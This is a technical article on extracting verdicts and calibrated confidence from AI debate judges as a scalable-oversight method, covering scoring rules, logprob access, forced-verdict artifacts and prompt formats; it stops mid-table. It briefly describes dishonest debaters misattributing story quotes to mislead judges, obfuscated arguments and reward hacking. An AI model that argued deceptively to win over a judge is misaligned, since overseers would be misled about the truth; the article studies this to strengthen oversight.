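# Reading a debate judge's verdict and confidence from text when token probabilities are unavailable

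## What a debate judge reports and what the report is for

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than whoever checks their work. Two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as one approach to scalable oversight, which means keeping human feedback accurate as AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them. The proposal assumes that truth is easier to argue for than falsehood when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws.

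A debate judge outputs a letter and perhaps a number, and the results of a debate experiment depend on that output. The letter is fairly easy to get, but the number, which is the judge's probability that each answer is right, is harder. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and experimenters who can see those probabilities can take the number from them. They don't always have that access. For example, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, lacked it for the model that argued in their debates. Experimenters without access can have the judge write down its confidence or ask it for a verdict many times.

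### The hidden-story experiment

Several later studies borrow their set-up from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Its questions come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and concern science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. Each question has two answers, the correct one and the wrong one that annotators found most tempting. The experimenters kept a question only if every annotator with unlimited time answered it correctly and fewer than half of those given 45 seconds did. So the experimenters know the right answer, and a judge who has not read the story should have trouble guessing it.

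Only the debaters read the story, which simulates the gap between a strong AI system and its weaker supervisor. Each debater defends one assigned answer over three rounds. In each round, both write arguments of at most 150 words at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. They may quote the story, and a program marks each quote as verified or unverified by checking whether its words occur in the text, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge has instructions to trust only verified quotes.

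The check covers only a quote's wording, so a dishonest debater can still misrepresent who said it. In one published transcript, the question is what a character named Paul is doing in Tangier. Two visitors to Earth tell each other why they are there. Paul is researching a source of meat, and the narrator is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The debater with the wrong answer quoted the narrator's line but attributed it to Paul. The words were in the story, and the human judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence. In another transcript, about whether two friends spent a hike prospecting or on a lesson about isotopes, the judge chose correctly with 85% confidence.

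Model judges in this experiment reason in writing and then end with a line that names A or B. They have no option to abstain. Human judges divided their probability between the two answers in steps of 5%, up to 95%, and could not enter 50%, so they also had to favor one answer.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks it questions. The assigned answer is correct half the time. Khan and colleagues let consultants write twice as much per round, so that the judge reads about the same amount of expert argument under both protocols. They average accuracy over the correct and incorrect assignments, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%.

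| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate wins clearly here, but the design helps it in two ways. Consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half of the time (Kenton and colleagues, 2024). The task also hides text from the judge. On tasks with no hidden text, such as mathematics and logic, Kenton and colleagues found that debate had little or no advantage over a weaker judge answering alone. Results are still mixed in late 2026. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges for an answer before and after a debate about an unfamiliar technology. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet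 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance (p = .068).

### What the verdict is for

All of the figures above are judge accuracies, which measure how often the judge's verdict matches the experimenters' answer key. Calculating them requires only the judge's choice of winner. When the judge also gives a probability, most of that information goes unused. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) count a verdict as correct whenever the judge puts more than 50% on the right answer, so 51% and 99% count the same.

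Deciding which verdicts to rely on is a different job, and a bare winner is no use for it. Suppose that a wrong verdict is expensive and that someone can look again at the doubtful cases. Then the judge's confidence has to separate the safe verdicts from the doubtful ones. When Khan and colleagues dropped the human verdicts below 75% confidence in debates where the judge only read the transcript, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%. The share that remains is the coverage. (With overall accuracy at 88%, the dropped verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time, which is better than the 55% to 70% that the judges had claimed for them.)

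An experimenter with an answer key can try different confidence cut-offs and see what accuracy each gives. The scores can even be badly inflated, as long as they rank verdicts sensibly. But debate is meant for questions where nobody has an answer key, so the cut-off has to be based on the reported confidence itself. A rule like "keep every verdict with at least a 90% chance of being right" then works only if verdicts the judge reports at 90% are right about 90% of the time.

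Developers can also train a model by rewarding whatever convinces the judge, and to start with, the judge only needs to name a winner. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) study a variant in which one model proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge labels the answer correct or incorrect. That label could serve directly as a reward. They argue that the kind of error matters more than the total number, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning gets rewarded, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. In three of their five pairings of debaters and judges, adding the critic cut the rate of wrongly accepted answers by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy.

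A probability gives a finer reward than a single verdict. If one speech brings the judge to 55% and another to 90%, a winner-only reward treats them as equally good because both win. To keep that difference, Arnesen and colleagues rewarded each speech with the confidence the judge was expected to have in the speaker's side at the end of the debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, derived a graded reward from plain verdicts instead. They sampled the judge eight times on each debate between a model solving a mathematics problem and its critic. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

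The probability can come from three sources. Token probabilities are the model's probabilities for writing "A" or "B" as its answer, rescaled to add up to one. Stated confidence is a number the judge writes, such as "85%". The vote fraction is the share of repeated verdicts on the same debate that go to one answer.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model's token probabilities can be trustworthy while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. They ask evaluators to make clear which of the two they are testing.

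### How to score a probability

For verdict number $i$ out of $N$, let $\hat p_i$ be the probability that the judge gives to the answer it picked, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Some confidence ratings need converting to probabilities before they can be scored. For example, Carro and colleagues use a scale from 0, "not at all confident", to 100, "extremely confident", and a judge who picks one of two answers with a rating of 10 surely does not mean that the other answer is 90% likely.

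A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ that the judge uses.}$$

Calibration is measured over many verdicts and is separate from accuracy. A judge who flips a coin between two answers and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the verdicts give no information about which answer is correct.

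Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. It sorts the verdicts into $M$ bins by confidence, say 50–60%, 60–70% and so on, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) rises when a judge's confidence is above or below its accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports an ECE of 0.11 for people judging human debaters, which means an average gap of 11 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that ECE changes with the choice of bins. A judge can also bring it to zero by reporting its overall accuracy every time. For example, a judge who is right 88% of the time and always writes "88%" has an ECE of zero, but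 these reports don't help identify which verdicts to drop.

In two-answer debates, a judge that treats the two positions differently can also appear perfectly calibrated or miscalibrated depending on which probability the experimenter records. Suppose a judge always reports 80%, picks A and B equally often, and is right 90% of the time when it picks A and 70% when it picks B. If the experimenter records confidence in the picked answer, as above, all the verdicts fall into one bin, the two errors cancel, and the ECE is 0. If the experimenter records the probability of answer A instead, the same verdicts fall into two bins, at 80% and 20%, each off by 10 points, and the ECE is 0.10. The two scores below are the same in both cases.

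The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier penalty is largest for confident errors, but never exceeds 1 per verdict. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a judge gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. If the judge's pick is right with probability $q$ and the judge reports $p$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. Its slope in $p$ is $2(p-q)$, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, at $p = q$.

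A judge who answers 50% every time scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges' scores went from 0.272 to 0.231 over a debate and from 0.266 to 0.335 over a consultancy. Both groups started slightly worse than the baseline, and only the debate group finished better than it.

The log score, written here so that lower is better, takes the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to whatever turned out to be true:

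$$\mathrm{LS} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl[\,y_i \ln \hat p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-\hat p_i)\,\bigr]$$

It punishes a judge for giving the truth a low probability, and there is no ceiling on the punishment. It too is proper. For single verdicts the two scores compare as follows:

| Stated confidence | Brier, if right | Brier, if wrong | Log, if right | Log, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
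| 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 1.90 |
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The Tangier judge was wrong with 55% confidence and received a penalty of 0.30 under the Brier score and 0.80 under the log score. The judge of the hike was right with 85% confidence and received penalties of 0.02 and 0.16. If the Tangier judge had said 95%, the Brier penalty would have tripled and the log penalty would have nearly quadrupled.

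The bottom row is a problem because a judge who states 100% and is wrong has given the truth a probability of zero. Since $-\ln 0$ is infinite, the average log loss over the whole experiment is infinite too, however good the other verdicts were. This hardly ever happens with token probabilities, because a model almost never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. It is more likely with written confidence, because judges tend to state round numbers and many scales allow 100, including the 50–100% scale of Arnesen and colleagues. Vote fractions have the same problem whenever all eight votes agree on the wrong answer. The 95% maximum that Khan and colleagues set for people happens to prevent it, since it limits the log loss on any verdict to 3.00.

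Experimenters commonly replace 100% with a slightly lower value before scoring, but the value they choose then affects the result. One wrong "100%" among a hundred verdicts adds 0.05 to the average log score if the cap is 99%, and 0.14 if it is 99.9999%. A log score computed from written confidence is hard to interpret unless experimenters report the cap with it.

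## When token probabilities are missing or misleading

### From two logprobs to one probability

Services that expose a model's token probabilities usually return their logarithms, or logprobs, and only for the most likely few tokens at each position. To get a debate judge's confidence, an experimenter finds the position where the judge names the winner, takes the logprobs of "A" and "B" there (call them $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$), and rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to one:

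$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A} + e^{\ell_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_A - \ell_B)}}$$

Suppose the logprobs are −0.25 for A and −1.60 for B. The probabilities are then $e^{-0.25} = 0.779$ and $e^{-1.60} = 0.202$. They add up to 0.981, and the remaining 0.019 is spread over other tokens. Dividing 0.779 by 0.981 gives 79% for A and leaves 21% for B.

The right-hand form of the equation shows that the rescaled probability depends only on the difference between the logprobs, which is 1.35 here. A judge with logprobs of −4.25 and −5.60 therefore also gets 79% for A, even though it had less than a 2% chance of writing A or B at that position. The other 98% might belong to a word like "Both" or "Looking" that starts a paragraph of reasoning. The rescaled figure doesn't show this, so experimenters should also record the sum of the two probabilities before rescaling.

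Different tokens can also spell the same label, for example with and without a space in front. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, add up the probabilities of all the tokens that spell each verdict before rescaling. Their judges answer YES or NO, and a loose matching rule counts 765 tokens in one model's vocabulary as NO, including "not" and "November". The loose rule barely changed their results, but it would be riskier with the label "A", because a reply can start with the English word "A" without giving a verdict, as in "A careful reading of the debate".

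Seeing only a short list of returned tokens is a minor problem. Gulati and Wunder recomputed their scores using only the top 20 tokens, and the ranking of answers hardly changed. At most 7 of 4,883 answers had neither verdict in the top 20. When only one label is missing, its probability can be no higher than that of the last token on the list. If A has 0.97 and the last listed token has 0.0005, the rescaled probability of A is above 99.9%.

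### Which models return logprobs

Access has narrowed since 2024. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists what the main commercial models returned up to the spring of 2026:

| Model | Logprobs returned? | Tokens listed per position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes | 20 |
| o1, GPT-5 | No | – |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Depends on settings | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 20 |
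| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | – |
| Claude, all versions | No | – |

(Hsiao's main text dates Google's withdrawal to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the detailed list already has 3.0 Pro, from November 2025, without logprobs.)

*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 returns logprobs only when reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies, is "none". Logprobs look mostly unavailable in the next generation. OpenAI's documentation page for GPT-6 Astra, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists effort levels from "low" to "max" but no "none". EvoLink, a company that resells access to the model, lists logprobs among the parameters that OpenAI removed, which is consistent but weaker evidence than a statement from OpenAI. OpenAI's model guide does give a "none" setting for the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra, but not for GPT-6.1 Sol, so Terra is more likely to return logprobs.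 A single test request would show whether it does.

Switching off a model's reasoning to get logprobs changes the judge. If the debates are meant for a judge that reasons, the resulting token probabilities come from a different and probably weaker judge.

Experimenters can see an open-weight model's full distribution over next tokens when they run it on their own machines, but they may not be able to when they rent it from a hosting company.

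### When the judge reasons before the verdict

Available logprobs can be misleading when the judge writes out its reasoning before naming a winner, as the model judges of Khan and colleagues did. Such a judge has usually already written which side won before it reaches the verdict token. The token's probability then measures how predictable the verdict is from the preceding text.

In symbols, let $d$ be the debate and $r$ the reasoning that the judge happens to write. The probability that the judge picks A is an average over everything it might have written:

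$$P(A \mid d) = \sum_r P(r \mid d)\, P(A \mid d, r)$$

The logprobs at the verdict position give only $P(A \mid d, r)$, the probability of A given the debate $d$ and the particular reasoning $r$ that the judge wrote. If a judge would reason its way to A in seven replies out of ten and to B in the other three, its overall probability for A is 70%, but the logprobs in each reply give close to 100% to whichever letter that reply ends on. Recovering the 70% takes many replies, and the experimenter can then simply count their verdicts.

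In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) found that a fact-checking judge that reasoned first never gave its chosen verdict a probability below 0.99998 in 279 replies. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check claims and summaries against source texts and return an analysis and a verdict in JSON. On their three public benchmarks, at least 99.4% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999.

Numbers in so small a range could still be useful if they were slightly lower for wrong verdicts than for correct ones. The usual test is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. On the three public benchmarks, GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities scored 0.37, 0.52 and 0.51. Three open-weight Qwen3.5 models did no better, at 0.33 to 0.49, and in four of six settings their wrong verdicts had higher average logprobs than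 their correct ones.

The same authors also report results that point the other way. On seven internal quality checks at the job site Indeed, where they work, GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities scored between 0.60 and 0.995. On one check, the token probabilities scored 0.91, while the confidence score that Qi and colleagues had built from the judge's written analysis scored 0.81. So a verdict token after reasoning sometimes carries information about errors, but nobody can tell in advance whether it will.

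An experimenter can avoid the problem by asking for the verdict with no reasoning in front of it. Gulati and Wunder did this with three open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, which judged their own solutions to mathematics problems. The scores were still extreme, with 68% to 96% of them within 0.02 of 0 or 1, depending on the model and the problem set. But they ranked answers far better than the bare verdicts did:

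| Model | Problem set | AUROC, YES/NO verdict only | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.52 | 0.70 |

This is the strongest evidence for token probabilities among the studies here. It only supports using them to rank answers, because Gulati and Wunder did not test whether the scores were calibrated. The ranking also depends on keeping all the decimals, since rounding to "0.99" or "1.00" would erase most of the differences between answers.

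### When the judge was not about to give a verdict

A judge model told to reply with a single letter may start explaining itself anyway. "A" and "B" still have logprobs at the position where the explanation begins, so the formula still produces a probability even though the model isn't giving a verdict there. Software that blocks every token except the permitted labels has the same effect, because it forces a verdict even when the model would otherwise have started with an explanation.

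Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured how reliable such a forced verdict is. Their judges compared two responses to the same instruction, which is close to a debate judge's task but without the debate. The judges were five open-weight models: Qwen3 in three sizes (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The pairs came from JudgeBench (620 pairs, mostly on technical questions) and LLMBar (419 short instruction-following comparisons). Each judge saw each pair in both orders, under a prompt that ended "Answer with exactly one character". The researchers turned off Qwen3's thinking mode.

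They then read the verdict in two ways. The first-token readout picked whichever label scored higher at the first position of the reply, even if the model would have written something else there. In the other, the judge wrote up to 500 tokens, and a program looked for an explicit decision such as "the answer is X". If it found none, the judge got one more try with 1,500 tokens.

On JudgeBench, each judge saw every pair of responses in both orders. The Qwen3 judges began at least one of their two replies without a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, compared with under 3% for Llama and Phi. The experimenters pooled the 924 such Qwen3 pairs and checked how often the verdict flipped when the responses swapped places. A judge that responds only to content should never flip. The verdict flipped on 89.7% of these pairs with the first-token readout and on 47.5% when the judge wrote out its reply, a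 difference of 42 percentage points (95% interval 37 to 47).

A pair flips when the judge prefers a different response after the two responses swap positions, which means it picked the same position both times. In 827 of the 829 pairs that flipped under the first-token readout, the judge picked the first position both times, so the forced verdict was hardly a judgment of the responses.

The table shows how this affects flip rates over whole benchmarks. The last column uses the first token when the judge led with a verdict and the written reply otherwise, so the two flip rates must match for a judge that always leads with a verdict.

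| Judge | Benchmark | Labels | Led with a verdict in both orders | Flips, first token only | Flips, written reply where needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | LLMBar | X/Y | 100% | 32% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 99.8% | 58% | 58% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | JudgeBench | X/Y | 97% | 54% | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 89% | 66% | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | 1/2 | 68% | 91% | 78% |
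| Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 66% | 88% | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | A/B | 66% | 85% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 51% | 73% | 51% |

A judge's characteristics don't predict very well how often it will lead with a verdict. With the same prompt and labels, Qwen3-8B always led with a verdict on LLMBar but did so only half the time on JudgeBench. Changing the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised the JudgeBench figure by 17 points. The middle-sized Qwen3 model complied more often than both the smaller and the larger one. An earlier study with a multiple-choice prompt found that Llama-3.1-8B opened with a valid answer only 9.5% of the time, compared with 99.8% here. An experimenter therefore has to measure the rate for the actual judge, prompt and task. Leading with a verdict also doesn't indicate good judgment, since Llama did so almost every time and still flipped on 58%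 of pairs.

This barely affects judge accuracy. In seven of the ten conditions that Villuri and colleagues ran, the two readouts differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the largest gap was 6.7 points. The differences were small because the judges were close to guessing on the affected pairs under either readout. A judge that always picks the first response is right in one of the two orders, so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing. A debate experiment that reports only accuracy averaged over both orders could therefore use forced verdicts without revealing the problem. The problem would matter when someone used the verdict on a single debate, for example to reward one debater or to decide whether a person should review it.

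A smaller problem is that judges that do open with a verdict sometimes write one letter, explain themselves, and end up endorsing the other response. Villuri and colleagues checked 300 pairs per judge and found this in 5.5% of the readable replies from Qwen3-4B, 5.4% from Phi-3.5-mini, 2.8% from Qwen3-8B and none from Llama. Phi's rate was among the highest even though it led with a verdict 97% of the time.

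The combined readout in the last column of the table also takes little compute, because the judge had to write out a reply for only 14.5% of presentations across the ten conditions. In debate experiments, however, it gives a winner for every debate but a token probability for only some, and the missing probabilities are likely to be in the hard cases where confidence matters most.

Llama and Phi produced only 19 pairs without a leading verdict, so the 42-point difference comes from Qwen3 alone. All the judges were small, and Villuri and colleagues compared only which label scored higher, not how large the resulting probabilities were. They also did not test an obvious remedy, which is to start the judge's reply for it with words like "The better response is", so that a label is the natural next token. Until someone tests this, they advise experimenters to report how often the judge leads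 with a verdict, which readout produced the results, and which labels the prompt used. Measuring how often the judge leads with a verdict needs no answer key and takes one pass of the model over each presentation.

### Token probabilities in an early debate experiment

Khan and colleagues tried token probabilities on debates in 2024, when OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo still returned them. They gave the model the transcripts that their human judges had read, took the logprobs of "A" and "B", and rescaled them as above. The model was overconfident under both debate and consultancy, whereas the human judges in debates were underconfident. Ranking verdicts by token probability still had some value, since accuracy was higher for debate than for consultancy at every level of coverage. But in consultancy, accuracy stayed low even among the few verdicts with the highest token probabilities.

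The model looked best calibrated on debates in which a human judge had questioned the debaters. Khan and colleagues suspect that it was picking up hints from the human's messages, so the result is weak evidence of how well it judges debates on its own.

They also swapped the positions of the two answers. When the swap reversed the verdict, they expected confidence near 50%, because the judge had no stable view of the debate. Average confidence was lower in those cases, but in a quarter of them the model remained more than 98% confident despite reversing its verdict. One of the two verdicts must be wrong, so at 98% confidence the pair has an average Brier score of $(0.02^2 + 0.98^2)/2 = 0.48$, almost twice as bad as answering 50% both times.

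Khan and colleagues thought that GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 before it was trained as an assistant, would have given better calibrated probabilities, but they couldn't use it because it chose A every time. These are old models, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to current judges. The swap test still works on any judge that returns logprobs, and it doesn't require an answer key.

### Choosing between token probabilities and text

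For a new debate experiment, the choice can go in this order:

1. If the analysis needs only the winner, let the judge write its reply and take the verdict from the text. Token probabilities add nothing that the analysis will use.
2. If the judge does not return logprobs with the settings it will have in the experiment, use text. Don't switch off its reasoning just to get them.
3. If the judge reasons before its verdict, use text for the confidence as well, either a stated confidence or the vote fraction.
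4. If the judge answers at once, run a sample of debates in both orders. Check that its most likely first token is nearly always one of the labels, then let it keep writing and check that it doesn't change its mind. If it fails either check, change the prompt or go back to text.
5. If it passes, use the token probabilities to rank verdicts. Treat them as probabilities only after testing their calibration on debates with known answers, and test stated confidence alongside them, since Hsiao found it the steadier signal on recent GPT models.

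## Choosing the question and parsing the answer

When the judge reports its confidence in text, the prompt determines what the number means. A reply of "70" can favour answer A under one prompt and answer B under another that differs by only a few words. The table gives six formats, each with a prompt that comes after the question, the two answers and the debate transcript.

| Format | End of the prompt | Example reply | Probability that A is right |
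|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which answer is correct? End with `VERDICT:` and A or B. | `VERDICT: B` | None from a single reply |
| Probability for one answer | How likely is it that answer A is correct? End with `P_A:` and a number from 0 to 100. | `P_A: 30` | 30% |
| Winner plus confidence | Pick an answer, then give the chance that your pick is right. End with `VERDICT:` and A or B, then `CONFIDENCE:` and a number from 50 to 100. | `VERDICT: B`, `CONFIDENCE: 70` | 100% − 70% = 30% |
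| Rating of each side | How well did each debater show that their answer is correct? End with `SCORE_A:` and `SCORE_B:`, each from 0 to 10. | `SCORE_A: 8`, `SCORE_B: 6` | None until fitted to known outcomes |
| Accept or reject | Is the proposed answer correct? End with `ACCEPT` or `REJECT`. | `ACCEPT` | None without the judge's error rates |
| Third option | Which answer is correct? End with `VERDICT:` and A, B or UNDECIDED. | `VERDICT: UNDECIDED` | 50% by convention, or set aside |

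### A winner, a probability, or both

Forced choice is easy to parse and gives judge accuracy directly, but a judge that barely prefers B writes the same reply as one that is sure of B. Gulati and Wunder describe such a verdict as the judge's probability reduced to one bit, which leaves many verdicts tied. Getting a probability for each debate requires another format or repeated verdicts.

Asking for the probability of one answer needs no conversion. A reply of exactly 50 doesn't indicate a winner, so the experimenter has to decide in advance how to count it (half a correct verdict is the natural choice). A worse problem is that the judge may report the probability of the other answer. After reasoning its way to B, it may write `P_A: 90` because it is 90% sure of B, and the experimenter can't detect the mistake from the number alone.

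Asking for a winner as well makes the slip visible, but it allows a new error, because "70% confident in B" and "70% that A is right" are different statements. The first gives A a 30% chance. Suppose a judge reports 70% confidence in every debate, picks A half of the time, and is right 70% of the time whichever answer it picks. It is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21. If a script stores every 70 as the probability of A, half of the records are backwards. The expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.20, and the Brier score rises to 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 the judge would get by answering 50% every time. The error can also improve the judge's score on a single debate. If the judge is 70% confident in B and A is right, the Brier score should be 0.49, but the script records 0.09.

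A judge's verdict and its stated confidence can also carry different information. Hsiao asked judges for True or False followed by a confidence from 0 to 100, then compared their verdicts with those that the best possible cut-off on confidence would have given. The cut-off did better for older models, whose verdicts left some of the information in the confidence unused, but the gap was close to zero for the leading models released after mid-2025.

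A judge's probabilities for two competing answers need not add up to one if it read a different transcript before giving each. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a judge that assigns 80% to the true answer after a truthful model argues for it, and 60% to the false answer after a lying model argues for that. Rescaling these to 57% and 43% would hide the judge's tendency to believe whoever is speaking. The paper instead uses the difference between the log probabilities, here $\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.6 = 0.29$, to measure how much a protocol rewards honesty. In a debate where two copies of one model write simultaneously, both cases produce the same transcript, so one probability is enough.

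They tested this on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a Brier-based version of the difference that cannot exceed 2. The difference was 0.28–0.37 under consultancy, 1.24 when the judge answered alone, and 1.37–1.42 under debate. Debate's advantage over the unaided judge is small for an experiment with only 100 problems.

### Rating each side

A rating has no fixed relation to a probability. Suppose a judge rates A at 8 out of 10 and B at 6. Dividing A's rating by the total gives A a probability of 8/14, or 57%. The softmax function, a common way to turn scores into probabilities, gives $e^8/(e^8+e^6)$, or 88%. Ratings of 4 and 3 also give 57% by the first rule, but 73% by the second. Nothing in the replies favors either rule.

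What matters is how often A turns out to be right when the judge gives ratings like these. An experimenter can estimate that by fitting a curve to debates with known answers:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b(r_A - r_B))}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two ratings, $b$ is the weight of each point of difference, and $a$ corrects for any general tendency to rate one side too highly. If $a = 0$ and A is right in 65% of the debates where it leads by two points, then $b = \ln(0.65/0.35)/2 \approx 0.31$, and ratings of 8 for A and 6 for B give a 65% probability that A is right. A one-point lead gives 58% and a four-point lead gives 78%. Equal ratings, which are common on short scales, give 50% and leave the debate without a winner.

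The fitted curve may not work for another judge, because models use rating scales very differently. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 opening speeches on 76 debate topics. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side, and the models received nearly the same instructions.

The stronger models ranked the speeches in roughly the same order as people did. GPT-4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.66 between its scores and the average human rating (1 would be perfect agreement), while models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly. But the models often gave lower scores than people did. Qwen2.5-72B gave speeches by expert human debaters about 4, as people did, but gave speeches by the much older GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. Interpreting this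 judge's scores with a curve fitted to human ratings would therefore produce large errors.

Combining judges helped only the weak ones. Three weak models had correlations of 0.38 to 0.40 individually and 0.45 when combined. An ensemble of fifteen stronger models reached 0.66, the same as GPT-4.1 alone.

These were ratings of speeches, and a good speech can defend a wrong answer. Five of the best judges rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above the human experts' speeches. Sternlicht and colleagues had no human ratings of the GPT-4.1 speeches, and they suspect that tidy structure explains part of the preference. In a debate experiment, it is safer to ask how well each debater showed that the answer is correct, as the prompt in the table does, than to ask who argued better.

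### Accepting or rejecting one answer

In some tasks, the judge assesses a single proposed solution with no rival answer, as in the programming and logic problems used by Elasky and colleagues. Judges typically accept these solutions too readily. Consultancy makes this worse, because hearing only the proposer's defence makes the judge more willing to agree whether or not the solution is right. Claude Opus 4.5, however, rejected too many correct solutions before it read any arguments.

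Plain accuracy can hide a judge's tendency to accept every answer. Qwen3.5-122B, one of the proposers, solves 74% of the programming problems when it answers directly, so a judge that accepted all its answers would be right about 74% of the time and would never catch an error. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. A label's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's uses of that label that are right and the share of cases deserving the label that get it. The judge that accepts everything scores 0.85 on "correct" and 0 on "incorrect", for a macro-F1 of 0.42. On this measure, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two.

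Converting `ACCEPT` to a probability requires the judge's error rates and the proposer's success rate. Let $\pi$ be the share of proposals that are correct, $t$ the share of correct proposals that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong ones that it accepts:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accept}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

With $t$ at 90% and $f$ at 40%, an accepted answer is 86% likely to be correct if the proposer is right 74% of the time, but only 69% likely if the proposer is right half the time. An experimenter who changes the proposer therefore has to redo the conversion, even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

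### Letting the judge stay undecided

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a research agenda, developed with New York University, in which a debate can end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. This option, called "graceful failures", is a response to obfuscated arguments, which persuade a judge but are too hard for the judge to check. If the judge must always name a winner, a debater can benefit from confusion. The update's experiments did not test this option. The judge chose between A and B, and training rewarded each debater with the difference between the judge's scores for the two letters.

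An undecided option helps only if judges use it, and Xu found that they often don't. The experiment tested fact-checking without debate. Judges received 285 claims from the AVeriTeC dataset, along with the evidence that human annotators had collected for each, and could use any of the dataset's four labels. The dataset labels 50 of the claims as supported, 50 as refuted, 150 as having conflicting evidence and 35 as having too little evidence. The main prompt strongly encouraged the "conflicting" label. It listed four situations that call for the label, instructed judges not to label mixed cases as refuted, and gave three worked examples. A neutral version only named the four labels and briefly explained each.

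The table shows how often each judge returned "supported" or "refuted" when the dataset called for neither.

| Judge | Conflicting evidence, main prompt | Conflicting evidence, neutral prompt | Too little evidence, main prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% | 9% |
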